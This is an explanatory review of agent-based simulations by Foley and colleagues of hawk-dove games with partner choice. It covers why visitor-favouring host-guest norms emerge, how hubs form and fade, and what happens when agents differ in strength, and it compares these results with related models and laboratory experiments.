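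Errors also mean that no outcome is strictly permanent, since some sequence of them could take a population from any state to any other. But a population would leave an established norm only if many errors happened in the same direction at about the same time. The simulations therefore show where populations are after a million rounds, not necessarily where they would stay forever.

In many real social networks, most people have a few connections and a few people, the hubs, have a great many. The usual explanation is preferential attachment, in which newcomers to a growing network tend to connect to those who are already popular. Foley and colleagues instead obtain hubs in a population of fixed size, where an agent becomes popular because it yields. In ten runs with 1,000 agents and no errors, heavily visited agents were more common than in a random network. This shows that the mechanism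 can produce hubs, but it is weak evidence that human networks form this way, because quite different processes can produce a similar distribution of connections.

### With and without partner choice

To isolate the effect of partner choice, Foley and colleagues ran a version of the model in which agents visit somebody at random every round. They kept everything else the same, including the separate weights for hosting and visiting, so agents could still learn either norm. They used 1,000 random seeds for this comparison, the numbers that determine the simulation's chance events. When hosts and visitors received equal payoffs, the runs without partner choice produced the even split that Skyrms predicts.

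With partner choice, the host-guest norm was by far the most common outcome. Foley and colleagues found this across the whole range of hawk-dove games with equal payoffs for both roles, leaving out only cases where x or y was close to 0 or 1. These runs used 20 agents, with δ and ε both set to 0.01.

The article shows the proportions as heatmap colors and curves but gives no percentages, so it is harder to tell exactly how large the majority is. In the summary from D'Amore-McKim School of Business, Riedl describes host-guest norms as the "vast majority" of final states and ownership norms as "quite rare". The simulation code is public, so anyone who needs exact proportions can generate them.

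Three years later, in *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley and colleagues found the same contrast again with an adapted version of their earlier model, averaging over 200 seeds. When differences in strength had no effect, random visits produced each norm equally often, and partner choice produced mostly the host-guest norm. This is good evidence that the result was not an accident of particular runs, but it doesn't show that agents with a different learning rule would behave the same way.

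In the standard setup, every agent begins by playing hawk half the time in each role. Foley and colleagues also tried random initial weights, so that some agents started out inclined to yield and others to attack. With these weights, partner choice led to the host-guest norm even more often. In the version with random visits, they mostly added noise.

Population size made little difference between 20 and 2,000 agents. To keep larger populations from learning more slowly because they have more hosts to try, Foley and colleagues scaled the initial ties so that they always add up to 19. A first visit that pays 1 then raises the chance of returning to that host by about five percentage points at either size, from 5.3% to 10.0% in a population of 20 and from 0.05% to 5.05% in a population of 2,000.

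The evidence on population size is hard to interpret, however, because the chart that compares sizes uses unequal payoffs. A host who yields to a hawk keeps 0.6, while a visitor who yields keeps only 0.3, so the average payoff is 0.8 under the host-guest norm and 0.65 under the ownership norm. This favors the host-guest norm even without partner choice. The 500-agent illustration uses equal payoffs, but its agents make no errors and it ends in a hybrid. Neither shows whether the bias weakens in large populations when payoffs are equal and agents make mistakes.

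### How hubs appear and fade

A few populations discover the host-guest norm straight away. In most of them, hubs appear first.

At the start, agents act at random and spread their visits evenly. By luck, some yield a little more often than others when they host. A visitor that attacks half the time earns 0.8 on average from a host that always yields, but only 0.1 from a host that always attacks, so visits shift towards the hosts that yield. Attacking these hosts earns more than sharing with them, so their visitors learn to attack. The hosts then learn to yield even more often and become hubs.

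The next stage begins when a hub visits another host that yields. The hub gets a high reward, so it returns and learns to play hawk as a visitor. It keeps learning from its own visitors to play dove at home, so it now follows the host-guest norm. Foley and colleagues found that once a few agents do this, the rest of the population quickly learns the norm too. Visitors then have no special reason to choose hubs, because they can do just as well with almost any host.

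In their 2021 paper, Foley and colleagues track how long this takes by measuring how unevenly visits are distributed. Their measure is the variance, across agents, of the number of visitors an agent can expect per round. It starts at 0, when every agent can expect one visitor. In a population of 20, it would average 1.12 in a comparable random network and reach 17.95 if a single hub attracted all the other agents. Averaged over many runs, the variance peaks at around round 5,000. The network remains noticeably uneven from about round 2,000 to round 50,000 and then becomes almost even, provided that differences in strength are small or have no effect. Individual runs vary a great deal, and some form a nearly perfect star while others hardly form hubs at all.

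The hubs decline slowly because of the learning rule. Once all hosts yield, a visitor gets a payoff of 1 wherever it goes, so it has no reason to leave the hub, and only errors weaken its habit of going there. With δ = 0.01, each visit replaces about 1% of the total weight of an agent's ties. With ε = 0.01, only 1% of visits go to a host picked at random. The habit therefore weakens by about one part in 10,000 per round. It takes roughly 7,000 rounds to halve and about 50,000 to disappear almost completely, in line with the simulations.

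Even when every visit gives the same reward, chance can lead an agent to return to some hosts more than others, as it led Ann to Bob. But different agents have different favorites, so no agent gets far more visitors than the rest.

Hubs are gone after the first twentieth of a million-round run and cannot be detected from the final state. But they last a long time relative to how many visits each agent makes. By the time hubs peak, each agent has made about 5,000 visits, whereas the people in Fabbri and colleagues' laboratory experiment played 30 rounds. If such learners had only a few thousand meetings each, they might never get past the stage in which a few agents yield to everyone else.

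## Why does partner choice favour the visitor, and when does it stop doing so?

Visitors who can choose their hosts go back to the ones they did well with, and most of those hosts yield. Attacking therefore gets these visitors more than it would if they visited hosts at random. Hosts don't have this advantage, because they can't pick out the visitors who yield.

### A biased sample of hosts

An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from Foley and colleagues, shows how this can tip a population. Let x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, so a visitor does better playing hawk once hosts yield more than 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the time. Suppose half of the hosts yield with probability 0.2 and the other half with 0.6.

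| How the visitor picks hosts | Host yields | Hawk earns | Dove earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At random** | 40% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| **In proportion to what each host pays** | 46% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| **In proportion to how often each host yields** | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **Only from the more yielding half** | 60% | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A visitor should yield if it picks hosts at random and attack if it picks in any of the other ways, even though the hosts are the same. Suppose it visits hosts in proportion to how often they yield, which is 60% of the time for the more yielding kind and 20% for the other. It then makes three visits to the more yielding kind for every visit to the other, so its host yields 3/4 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 50% of the time. Picking by payoff is closer to what Roth-Erev learners do. The row for picking by payoff assumes a visitor that still attacks half the time, which earns an average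 of 0.54 from a more yielding host and 0.28 from a less yielding one.

Partner choice favours the visitor only if some hosts yield more often than others. If visits are proportional to yielding, the visitor meets a yielding host with probability m + v/m, where m is the average yielding rate across hosts and v is its variance. In this example, m is 0.4 and v is 0.04, so the probability is 0.4 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.5. If every host yielded 40% of the time, v would be zero and the probability would be 0.4, the same as without choice. This is probably why random initial weights, which make hosts differ from the start, led to the host-guest norm even more often.

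Once visitors attack more than 57% of the time, a host does better by yielding than by fighting. Hosts then yield more, which gives visitors still more reason to attack. The same feedback breaks up the mixed equilibrium when agents meet at random. In that case chance decides which role starts to win, whereas partner choice gives visitors an early advantage.

There is no equivalent route to the ownership norm. That would require attacking hosts to become popular, but a visitor can earn at most 0.3 from such a host. Hosts also can't seek out visitors that yield. So populations form hubs that yield and never hubs that attack. A hub already yields at home, which is half of the host-guest norm. To follow the ownership norm, it would have to learn to attack at home while its visitors keep reinforcing yielding.

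The biased sample can arise without hubs, however, as long as some hosts yield more than others. Foley and colleagues found that when agents learn how to behave faster than they learn whom to visit, they settle on a norm early and visits stay fairly even throughout.

### Who controls the tie

Partner choice favours the agent that chooses, whether or not that agent is also the one that travels. If hosts picked their visitors and visitors had no say, hosts would meet yielding visitors disproportionately often, and the population should tend towards the ownership norm.

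This makes it harder to accept Foley and colleagues' suggestion that their result may explain why host-guest conventions are so common among people. Somebody who gives a dinner usually decides whom to invite, so under the model the host should get the last appetizer. The model fits a friend who drops by unannounced, or a customer choosing between shops, much better than it fits a dinner party.

In many relationships both sides have a say, and Foley and colleagues also ran a version in which host and visitor both update their tie after a meeting. It usually produced a yielding hub surrounded by hawks. But those runs also seem to have dropped the separate weights for hosting and visiting, which rules out both norms, so they don't show what shared control alone would do.

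Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi (2009), in *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game*, studied a different model with two-sided ties. Its 1,000 agents have about ten neighbors each. An agent plays the same action towards all its neighbors and sometimes copies a neighbor that earns more. Each tie has a separate strength for each party, which rises when the other party plays dove and falls when it plays hawk. Dissatisfied agents try to cut their weak ties. The other party may object, but if the cut goes through, the agent usually finds a replacement among its neighbors' neighbors.

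Doves took over in almost all cases. With x = 0.5 and y = 0.75, for example, a population that mixes at random should be two thirds doves, but these populations ended up with only doves. With most payoffs, doves could take over even when just 1% of the agents started as doves. Tomassini and colleagues then turned the best-connected 30% of doves into hawks all at once. With x = 0.25 and y = 0.625, doves recovered in all 50 runs. Doves were less secure with x near 0.05 and y near 0.53, where an agent that yields to a hawk gets almost nothing. When agents also rarely reconsidered their ties, hawks took over permanently in half of the runs.

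Freedom to choose partners works against aggression in this model because doves can escape hawks, who are then left with each other. A host in Foley and colleagues' model can't escape anybody. Two-sided ties may not explain the whole difference, though, because Tomassini and colleagues' agents also imitate each other and have no roles. Their payoffs also give two doves at least as much in total as a hawk and a dove, so they would have gained little from a norm about who takes the prize.

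People seem to choose something in between. *Equilibrium Selection under Limited Control* (Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt, 2013) mentions experiments by Tsvetkova and Buskens in which a link needed both players' agreement. The participants favored fair outcomes, and some alternated between hawk and dove from one period to the next so that everybody earned the same.

### Refusing visitors

Hosts in Foley and colleagues' model accept every visitor. Letting them refuse visitors might change little on its own, because a host earns 0.2 when it yields to a hawk and nothing when it has no visitor. Refusal becomes valuable when a host has room for only one visitor at a time. A popular host would then prefer a visitor that shares, which earns the host 0.6, to one that attacks, which earns it 0.2. It might also learn that it can attack the more peaceful visitor and earn 1. Hosts would in effect be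 choosing their partners, and the bias would start to shift in the hosts' favour. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the payoffs, not from a simulation, so it is unknown how much room a host would need for the visitor to keep the advantage.

Limited room would also prevent a single agent from serving a whole population. If all 19 others visited the same yielding host and it could take only one, the other 18 would earn nothing and start to look elsewhere. Hubs would be smaller and would probably fade sooner. The norm could still spread, because visitors can learn to attack by visiting any host that yields.

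The model also assumes that any visit is at least as good for the host as no visit. In an ordinary hawk-dove game, only the differences between the payoffs matter, but when the number of meetings can vary, so does the comparison between a bad meeting and no meeting. A host that yields to 19 hawks earns 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 per round from them. If each of those visits instead left it 0.1 worse off than no visit, it would lose 1.9 per round.

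Learners that only compare yielding with fighting would not take into account that yielding attracts visitors. They keep yielding as long as fighting is worse, and visitors keep coming. A host that could connect its own behaviour with the number of visitors it gets would have a reason to fight occasionally to keep them away. The host-guest norm is therefore strongest where hosts want visitors, as shops do, and weakest where visits are a burden.

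### Treating each partner differently

An agent in Foley and colleagues' model has one way of behaving as a visitor, whoever the host is. Bramoullé, López-Pintado and colleagues (2004), in *Network formation and anti-coordination games*, make a similar assumption because, if players could choose a different action for each partner, the structure of the network would not affect what they do in any particular game. They think the assumption suits choices that are hard to vary, such as a profession.

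Agents that remember individuals could settle a separate rule with each one. Ann might take the prize at Bob's house and yield at Carol's. If she can choose whom to visit, she will still go to Bob's more often. Suppose half of her hosts yield to her and she yields to the other half, so that a visit is worth either 1 or 0.2 to her. If she visits each host in proportion to what the visit is worth, five of every six visits are to hosts that yield. Somebody who only counted meetings would find the visitor taking the prize 83% of the time and might report a host-guest norm, although Ann has no general rule about hosts. Watching what she does with a host she has never met would show whether she has such a rule.

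### Payoffs that favor the host

So far, hosts and visitors have lost the same amount by yielding. Foley and colleagues also tried payoffs that let a visitor who yields keep more than a host who yields, which makes the ownership norm more efficient. Without partner choice, the share of populations that reached the ownership norm rose roughly in proportion to this bias, but with partner choice the host-guest norm remained more common unless the bias was very strong.

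In one set of runs, a host who yields to a hawk keeps 0.4 and a host who shares gets 0.5. The visitor's payoffs vary. Sharing is worth between 0.2 and 0.9 to it, and yielding to a hawk always pays 0.1 less than that. At the upper end, the ownership norm averages 0.9 and the host-guest norm 0.7. (The caption of the chart describes the direction of the bias the other way round, which fits neither the payoffs nor the article's own discussion.)

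The biased sample helps to explain why a moderate bias in the payoffs isn't enough to produce the ownership norm. Suppose sharing is worth 0.6 to the visitor and yielding 0.5, and everybody starts out playing hawk half the time. A visitor who picks hosts at random earns 0.50 from hawk and 0.55 from dove, while a host earns 0.50 from hawk and 0.45 from dove. Visitors should therefore learn to play dove and hosts to play hawk, which is the ownership norm. But a visitor that has found a host who plays dove 60% of the time earns 0.60 from hawk and only 0.56 from dove. It learns to play hawk, and its host learns to play dove even more. If sharing were worth 0.9 to the visitor and yielding 0.8, the visitor would have to find a host who plays dove 89% of the time before hawk earned more, and hardly any hosts do that early on.

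So partner choice can lead a population to the less efficient of two norms. In the moderate example, agents who host as often as they visit would average 0.75 under the ownership norm but only 0.70 under the host-guest norm.

### How fast agents learn whom to visit

If a biased sample of hosts causes the host-guest norm, the norm should appear less often when agents learn more slowly whom to visit. Foley and colleagues slowed this learning by raising the starting weights of the ties, so that each reward makes up a smaller part of the total. With weights ten times the standard ones, a first visit that pays 1 raises the chance of returning to that host to 5.8%, instead of 10.0%. The norm did appear less often when partner learning was slower.

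It is hard to tell how much less often. Foley and colleagues cite this result as support for their explanation, but they also describe the overall effect of learning speed on behaviour as relatively small. Both can be true if the norm stayed dominant at all the speeds they tested. It can't stay dominant at every possible speed, because agents whose ties never changed would visit at random, and random visits split the norms evenly.

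If agents make no errors and learn very quickly which partners to choose, they commit to a yielding host before any of them has learned to behave differently at home and away. The population then gets stuck with a hub or a hybrid.

### When losing the territory is a disaster

A host that yields in the simulations can host again in the next round. Foley and colleagues take this to mean that owners who give way either keep their territory or easily find another. They also assume that no agent dies or loses every chance to reproduce by yielding too often. They say that if territories were scarce and animals needed one to survive, the contest would become partly zero-sum and the outcome might differ.

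Smead and Forber (2020), in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, use this to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks ownership is a convention. Ownership would be a convention when the stakes are low, but populations rarely arrive at it then. They usually do arrive at it when the stakes are high, but in that case it is no longer a convention.

The hawk-dove payoffs show how the high-stakes half might work. Suppose that losing a territory is worse for an owner than a fight, so that x is −0.1 for hosts instead of 0.2. Whatever the visitor does, a host then does better by fighting, so the visitor's best reply is to yield. The ownership norm is the only stable rule, and it isn't a convention because no other rule would have worked.

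Smead and Forber add that a norm can begin as a necessity and later become a convention. If territories became plentiful and x rose to 0.2, both norms would be stable, but the population would already respect owners and nobody would gain by deviating alone. The norm would have become a convention without anybody changing their behaviour, so the payoffs a population faces today don't reveal how its norm arose.

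The argument doesn't fully explain animal behaviour. It relies on models in which visitors learn from rewards whom to visit. In Kokko and colleagues' model, floaters inspect territories without learning which owners to challenge, and respect for owners evolved in most cases. The low frequency of ownership under partner choice is therefore weak evidence about species whose intruders can't choose in this way. The argument also fits speckled wood butterflies poorly, since residents win even though the patches they defend are short-lived.

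### When a visit costs something

Every agent in Foley and colleagues' model has to make one visit per round, and nothing is deducted from its payoff for doing so. In Bramoullé and colleagues' model, players decide how many links to start, and a charge is deducted from their payoff for each one. Nobody can refuse a link. Any two linked players play one game, and each player uses the same action with everybody. The main analysis doesn't include learning. It works out the equilibria, where no player would gain by changing her links or her action.

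The hawk-dove game is one of three kinds of game they analyse. The table applies their results to 20 players with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6. The last column gives the numbers of hawks possible in a strict equilibrium.

| Cost of starting a link | Who starts links between hawks and doves | Do doves link to doves? | Hawks among 20 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | Either side | Yes | 13 to 16 |
| **0.4** | Only hawks | Yes | 13 to 19 |
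| **0.8** | Only hawks | No | 10 to 19 |
| **Above 1** | Nobody | No | No links at all |

When starting a link reduces a player's payoff by 0.4, a hawk gains a net 0.6 by linking to a dove, while a dove who linked to a hawk would lose a net 0.2. So whenever a hawk and a dove meet, the hawk started the meeting. This looks like the host-guest norm, but it arises because meeting somebody who might resist is worth the deduction only to players who expect to take the prize. This is a separate reason for visitors to be aggressive, and it can't operate in Foley and colleagues' simulations, where everybody has to visit.

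However, hawks would attack whether hosting or visiting, and doves yield to everyone, even when they visit each other, so this isn't a norm about roles. With 13 hawks and 7 doves, hawks start 91 links and doves start 21.

The doves do better than the hawks in that equilibrium. Each hawk earns 7 × 0.6 = 4.2. A dove earns 2.6 from the hawks and 3.6 from the other doves, and the roughly three links she forms reduce her total to 5.0 on average. Players who choose the rarer action get more partners, which Bramoullé and colleagues call the advantage of being on the short side. The yielding hub in Foley and colleagues' simulations earns more than anyone else for a similar reason.

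If all 20 players chose dove, they would earn 7.6 on average, because every pair would be worth linking. In equilibrium, the 78 pairs of hawks never meet. Bramoullé and colleagues also let players revise their choices over time, with occasional random changes, and found that this did not single out one strict equilibrium. Theory therefore only loosely limits how many hawks to expect.

### People who choose their links

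Several laboratory experiments have used games of this type. In *Forward-looking behavior in Hawk–Dove games in endogenous networks*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Ott (2012) let participants change their links and their action at any moment. The researchers suspected that people have norms about who starts a link and pays for it, and that players consider these norms before they act. The data supported this. Configurations that would be stable among players who foresee how others will re-link occurred more often than ordinary equilibria, although they lasted no longer. Participants' foresight was limited, since they tended to take a short-term profit when one was available. An earlier version of the work, *Myopically forward-looking agents in a network formation game* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Ott, 2008), also found that a model with one step of foresight fits the data much better than standard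 equilibrium.

In the 2013 experiment by Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt, 162 students in Karlsruhe played in groups of six for 50 periods. When two players were linked, two hawks got 20 points each, two doves got 60 each, and a hawk linked to a dove got 80 while the dove got 40. Starting a link cost 50 points. In an equilibrium of the one-shot game, at least three of the six players choose hawk, but the group's total payoff would be highest with one hawk or none.

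These payoffs show why foresight matters. Suppose that three players are hawks and three are doves. A hawk earns 3 × (80 − 50) = 90. If she switched to dove and nobody else reacted, she would earn 3 × (60 − 50) = 30, so in an ordinary equilibrium analysis she stays a hawk. But the two remaining hawks would want to link to her at their own expense, and each of these links would bring her 40, raising her total to 110. A player who expects that reaction becomes a dove because being one attracts visitors.

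When participants could change both links and actions in every period, the groups averaged 2.03 hawks over the first 49 periods, fewer than the equilibrium minimum. In the last period, the average rose to 3.11. Berninghaus and colleagues explain the earlier restraint by the threat of punishment in a repeated game, which disappears when no periods are left. But the rise is equally consistent with participants anticipating how links would change, since nobody can re-link after the last period either.

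In another treatment, the links were fixed for four periods out of every five, so people could not change partners during those periods. The average rose to 2.51 hawks. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant, but it suggests that people restrain themselves partly because others are free to choose their partners.

Participants did not choose links exactly as the theory predicts. They made 82% of the possible links between hawks and doves, and doves rarely started them, with the share of links from a dove to a hawk at 11%. But they also made 35% of the possible links between two hawks, which lose money. Two doves often failed to link, although both would have gained, and each had reason to wait for the other to pay for the link. *Complexity of Networking* (Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt, 2011), which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes such deviations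 to the difficulty of choosing links and actions together. When actions were fixed and participants chose only their links, they made 94% of the hawk-dove links, and the share that doves started fell to 3%.

In these groups, the player who started a meeting was usually the aggressive one. The experiments support the idea that choosers seek out people who yield. But participants had to use one action with everybody, so the experiments can't show whether people would learn a host-guest norm of yielding at home and attacking when away.

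### Convention or bargaining power?

A strong objection is that this result may have little to do with convention. Visitors can go elsewhere and hosts can't, and in bargaining the side with the better alternative usually gets more. That would explain why the visitors' advantage disappears when visits are random and shrinks when agents are slow to change hosts.

A visitor's threat to leave works only if losing the visitor affects how the host behaves. In Foley and colleagues' simulations, hosts respond only to what each action earned in a meeting, not to how many visitors they get, so the threat doesn't describe what happens there.

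How much a visitor gains by leaving also depends on the norm. Under the ownership norm, a dissatisfied visitor can leave, but every other host would attack it too, so it would still earn 0.2. Being free to leave therefore gives it no bargaining power, which is why the ownership norm can survive in a population with partner choice.

A cleaner test would be to let a population reach the host-guest norm and then make all visits random. The norm would persist, because yielding would still be a host's best reply to a hawk, and attacking would still be a visitor's best reply to a dove. If the visitors' advantage came from being able to leave, hosts should instead start to resist, because random visits would remove that power.

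Partner choice determines which norm these learners reach. As with other conventions, the norm then lasts because nobody gains by breaking it alone. The process that produced the norm can be called bargaining, but the norm doesn't need continued bargaining power to survive.

The objection is much stronger for agents that look ahead. Take a population of 20 under the ownership norm with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, where a host earns 1 per round from an average of one visitor. Suppose one host starts to yield. Visitors earn 0.6 from that host and 0.2 from any other, so they have a reason to return. If all 19 others came, the host would earn 11.4 per round while they still played dove, and 3.8 after they had learned to attack. Both are more than 1, so a host that foresaw this would yield on purpose, and other hosts would have to yield too or lose their visitors. This competition for visitors makes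 the ownership norm unstable in a way that an ordinary equilibrium check doesn't detect.

A host that abandoned the host-guest norm would gain nothing comparable, since by fighting it would lose the 0.2 now and its visitors later. Foresight should therefore strengthen the visitor's advantage, but only while hosts have room for many visitors and gain from each. A host with room for only one visitor would give up a payoff of 1 for 0.6, and soon for 0.2, so it would do better to keep fighting.

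## Does the norm survive when some agents are stronger than others?

The agents in the 2018 simulations were equally good at fighting, and a fight left both sides with nothing. But many real disputes have a likely winner, and a host has less reason to yield to a visitor it could beat. In *Avoiding the bullies* (2021), Foley and colleagues rank the agents by strength and test whether the host-guest norm survives.

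The agents learn in the same way as in the 2018 model, but each has a rank from 1, the strongest, to N. When two hawks meet, the stronger one earns f and the other earns 0, however close their ranks are. Agents cannot see anybody's rank, so they can learn whom they can beat only from their payoffs. Foley and colleagues vary f from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where winning a fight earns as much as meeting no resistance. Their standard example has 20 agents with x = 0.4 and y = 0.6.

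### The point at which attacking always pays

The strongest agent wins every fight. Against a dove, it earns 1 by attacking and 0.6 by yielding, so it should attack. Against a hawk, it earns f by attacking and 0.4 by yielding. If f is below 0.4, it should yield to hawks like everybody else. If f is above 0.4, it does better by attacking whatever the other agent does, and at exactly 0.4 it loses nothing by attacking. In general, it can attack every agent without earning less than it would by yielding if f ≥ x, regardless of y or the population size.

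Weaker agents lose some of their fights, so they need a larger f before attacking always pays. As Foley and colleagues show in their supplement, an agent of rank i that meets others at random outranks its opponent with probability

R = 1 − (i − 1)/(N − 1).

If all its opponents attacked, it would earn Rf on average by attacking and x by yielding. Attacking is therefore at least as good as yielding, whatever the others do, when Rf ≥ x. Solving for the rank gives

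i ≤ 1 + (N − 1)(1 − x/f).

With 20 agents and x = 0.4, the number of agents that should always attack grows quickly once f passes the threshold.

| f | Agents that should always attack |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.4** | 0 |
| **0.4** | 1 |
| **0.5** | 4 |
| **0.6** | 7 |
| **0.7** | 9 |
| **0.76** | 10 |
| **1** | 12 |

### Random visits

When f is below x, populations with random visits reach each norm equally often, just as they do when strength makes no difference. Once f passes x, the strongest agents start to attack both at home and away. Foley and colleagues call them bullies. The other agents keep following whichever norm the population reached, because most of the agents they meet still follow it.

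Even the weakest agent can go on attacking when it visits. Suppose the population follows the host-guest norm except for a few bullies. Attacking earns the weakest agent 1 from each host that yields and nothing from a bully, while playing dove would earn it 0.6 from a host that yields and 0.4 from a bully. Attacking therefore earns more as long as at most nine of the other 19 agents are bullies.

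By this reasoning, the norm should collapse when f reaches 0.76. In the simulations it broke down earlier, near f = 0.7, and Foley and colleagues note that the learning process can shift the exact point. The stronger half of the population then always attacks and the weaker half always yields, so behaviour depends on rank instead of who is visiting.

Bullies cause many fights well before that, because agents that follow the norm keep meeting them. With f = 0.6 and seven bullies, about a third of all visits under the host-guest norm would be attacks on a host that fights back, close to the 31% of interactions that ended in a fight in the simulations. Each fight earns the two agents a total of 0.6, whereas an attacker and a host that yields earn a total of 1.4.

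### Partner choice leaves the strongest without visitors

When agents choose whom to visit, the norm never collapses, even with f = 1. The strongest agents still become bullies once f passes x, but hardly any agents visit them. As in the 2018 model, agents learn to avoid hosts that give them nothing, and soon nearly all their visits are to hosts that yield or that they can beat.

There are also far fewer bullies, which Foley and colleagues define as agents that play hawk at least 80% of the time in both roles. Their share peaks at around 20% of the population at f = 0.7, whereas the calculation for random visits gives 45% (nine agents out of 20). The share is lower because agents seek out hosts they outrank instead of visiting at random, so a host of middling strength mostly receives stronger visitors and does better by yielding.

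The share of bullies falls again when strength matters even more, to around 15% at f = 0.9, so a very large advantage in strength can preserve the norm better than a moderate one. With f = 0.7, the strongest agent earns 1 from a host that yields but only 0.7 from one that resists, so it prefers hosts that yield. As f approaches 1, it earns almost the same from either kind of host and stops preferring those that yield. The agents ranked just below it then receive more visits from an opponent they cannot beat, which gives them a reason to yield when they host.

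The bullies that Foley and colleagues describe as isolated are isolated only as hosts. They still visit another agent every round, and their hosts can't turn them away. Partner choice lets weak agents avoid fights by not visiting bullies, but they still have to yield when a bully visits them.

### Why the ownership norm disappears

Below the threshold, partner choice makes the ownership norm uncommon. Above it, every population in the simulations settled on the host-guest norm.

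The second-weakest agent shows why. Suppose it lives under the ownership norm and f = 0.6. It can beat only one of the other 19 agents. If it visits agents at random, attacking earns it an average of 0.6/19, or about 0.03, and yielding earns 0.4. If it can choose whom to visit, it can visit the weakest agent every time and earn 0.6 by attacking. The weakest agent loses all these fights, so it learns to yield, and from then on the visitor earns 1.

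Every agent except the weakest can find another agent to beat this way. Visitors therefore learn to attack, and hosts that are weaker than most of their visitors learn to yield. Once enough hosts yield, the weakest agent can also attack when it visits.

The norm also survived when Foley and colleagues slowed down partner learning. The visitor attacked and the host yielded in about 98% of interactions at f = 0.7, and in about 90% at f = 0.2. In the most extreme test, agents added only a hundred-thousandth of each payoff to their ties. But old ties still faded by 1% per round, so after about 1,000 rounds these small additions outweighed the ties an agent started with, and partner learning proceeded at its normal speed. The test therefore delayed partner choice only briefly in a run of a million rounds, and is weak evidence about agents that are always slow to change partners.

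### Who ends up richer

With random visits, the strongest agents earn the most, because everyone receives one visitor per round on average and the strongest win their fights. Partner choice reverses the order, so the weakest agent earns the most and the bullies earn the least.

A rough calculation with f = 0.6 shows how large the difference can be. The random-visit case assumes seven bullies in a population that otherwise follows the host-guest norm. The partner-choice case assumes that each agent divides its visits equally among the agents it outranks, that the weakest agent visits anyone who yields, and that every host with visitors yields.

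| Earnings per round | Random visits | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongest agent** | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| **Tenth-ranked agent** | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| **Weakest agent** | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Under partner choice, the strongest and weakest agents each earn 1 from their own visit. The strongest earns nothing at home, while the weakest hosts about 3.5 visitors per round and earns 0.4 from each. Like the yielding hubs of the 2018 model, the weakest agent becomes rich because it has room for many visitors and gains a little from each. The simulations show the same ordering, although the earnings of weak agents vary a lot from run to run.

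However, popular hosts are less dominant than those hubs. When f is 0.7 or more, visits spread over so many weaker hosts that large hubs almost never form.

### When earnings determine strength

With fixed ranks, a bully stays strong no matter how little it earns. Foley and colleagues therefore also let wealth determine strength, re-ranking the agents every 1,000 rounds by their accumulated earnings.

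If f is at least x, agents now rise and fall in cycles. A weak host that yields attracts visitors, accumulates earnings and moves up the ranking. Once it can win most fights, it learns to attack its visitors. They stop coming, its earnings fall behind and it drops in rank until yielding is the better choice again. When it visits others, it plays hawk nearly every time, whatever its rank.

In a population of 20, each agent spends about 5% of its time at each rank. Agents that reach the top rank tend to come from the bottom, since only the lowest-ranked host attracts enough visitors to climb that far. A larger f shortens the cycles because it makes strong agents turn aggressive sooner.

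When ranks change, about 11% of interactions are fights, fewer than with random visits but more than with partner choice and fixed ranks. Visitors cannot see that a host that used to yield has become strong, so they find out only by losing to it.

All agents earn about the same over a long run, although their earnings at any given time are unequal. But when ties faded at a hundredth of the normal rate and f was 0.4, a quarter of the simulations had cycles longer than the million rounds simulated. Agents whose lives are shorter than a cycle would experience it as a permanent hierarchy. Foley and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the rich often keep getting richer even though people can change whom they deal with.

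Changing ranks have no such effect when visits are random. Bullies then earn the most, which keeps them at the top.

The cycles also depend on hosts who yield being able to accumulate wealth. When Foley and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount per interaction in calculating the ranks, hosting attackers no longer helped a weak agent rise, and ranks changed randomly instead of cycling. The host-guest norm still emerged. But the agents still learned from the original payoffs, so this test doesn't cover fights that cause real harm either.

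### A convention without an alternative

Above the threshold, partner choice leaves only the host-guest norm. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that this norm may then not count as a convention, because definitions such as Lewis's require an alternative.

O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, proposes treating conventionality as a matter of degree. Her measure is the entropy of the possible outcomes, which is higher the harder it is to predict which one a population will reach. Under random visits, the two norms are equally likely, so the score is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If partner choice among equals led to the host-guest norm nine times out of ten, the score would be 0.47. Above the threshold, the outcome is certain and the score is 0. Partner choice therefore makes the norm less conventional even when all agents are equally strong, and differences in strength remove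 the remaining conventionality.

O'Connor points out that the score depends on how one represents the situation. If whether agents choose their partners is also left open, the ownership norm is a real possibility again. *Convention for One* (2026) treats convention as a vague category with borderline cases, and this looks like one. But when a population's partner choice is taken as given, it seems more accurate to say that the agents' circumstances determine the rule. Smead and Forber object to calling ownership a convention when the stakes are high, and their objection applies here to the host-guest norm.

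### Hidden strength and free exit

The norm's survival depends heavily on hosts being unable to recognise their visitors. With f = 0.6, the tenth-ranked agent would earn 0.6 by fighting the weakest agent, but it yields and earns 0.4 because it has to treat all visitors the same way and most of them are stronger than it is. A host that recognised weaker visitors would fight them, and the population would probably move towards a rule that the stronger agent takes the prize.

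*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that can see each other's power but cannot choose their partners. In its repeated snowdrift game, a strategy of cooperating with equals and stronger agents while exploiting weaker ones prevailed when agents were not very likely to meet again. Larger differences in power also reduced cooperation overall. The comparison is imperfect because power in this model means being able to give a partner larger benefits, not winning fights. But the result supports the idea that visible power encourages rules about power. The stable pecking orders among trained agents in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) support it too.

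Agents in Foley and colleagues' model can also leave a bully without losing anything. *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality* (Perret and Currie, 2023) shows that even a small loss from leaving can greatly increase inequality. In its model, the leader of each group takes as much from its members as it can without driving them to another group. When members can move without loss, competition between leaders pushes inequality down to its minimum. But suppose members who move lose 2.5% of what they would get elsewhere. If the best neighbouring group leaves its members 90% of their resources, a leader needs to leave its own members only 87.75%. Other leaders can then lower their members' shares in the same way, and without random errors inequality eventually rises to its maximum.

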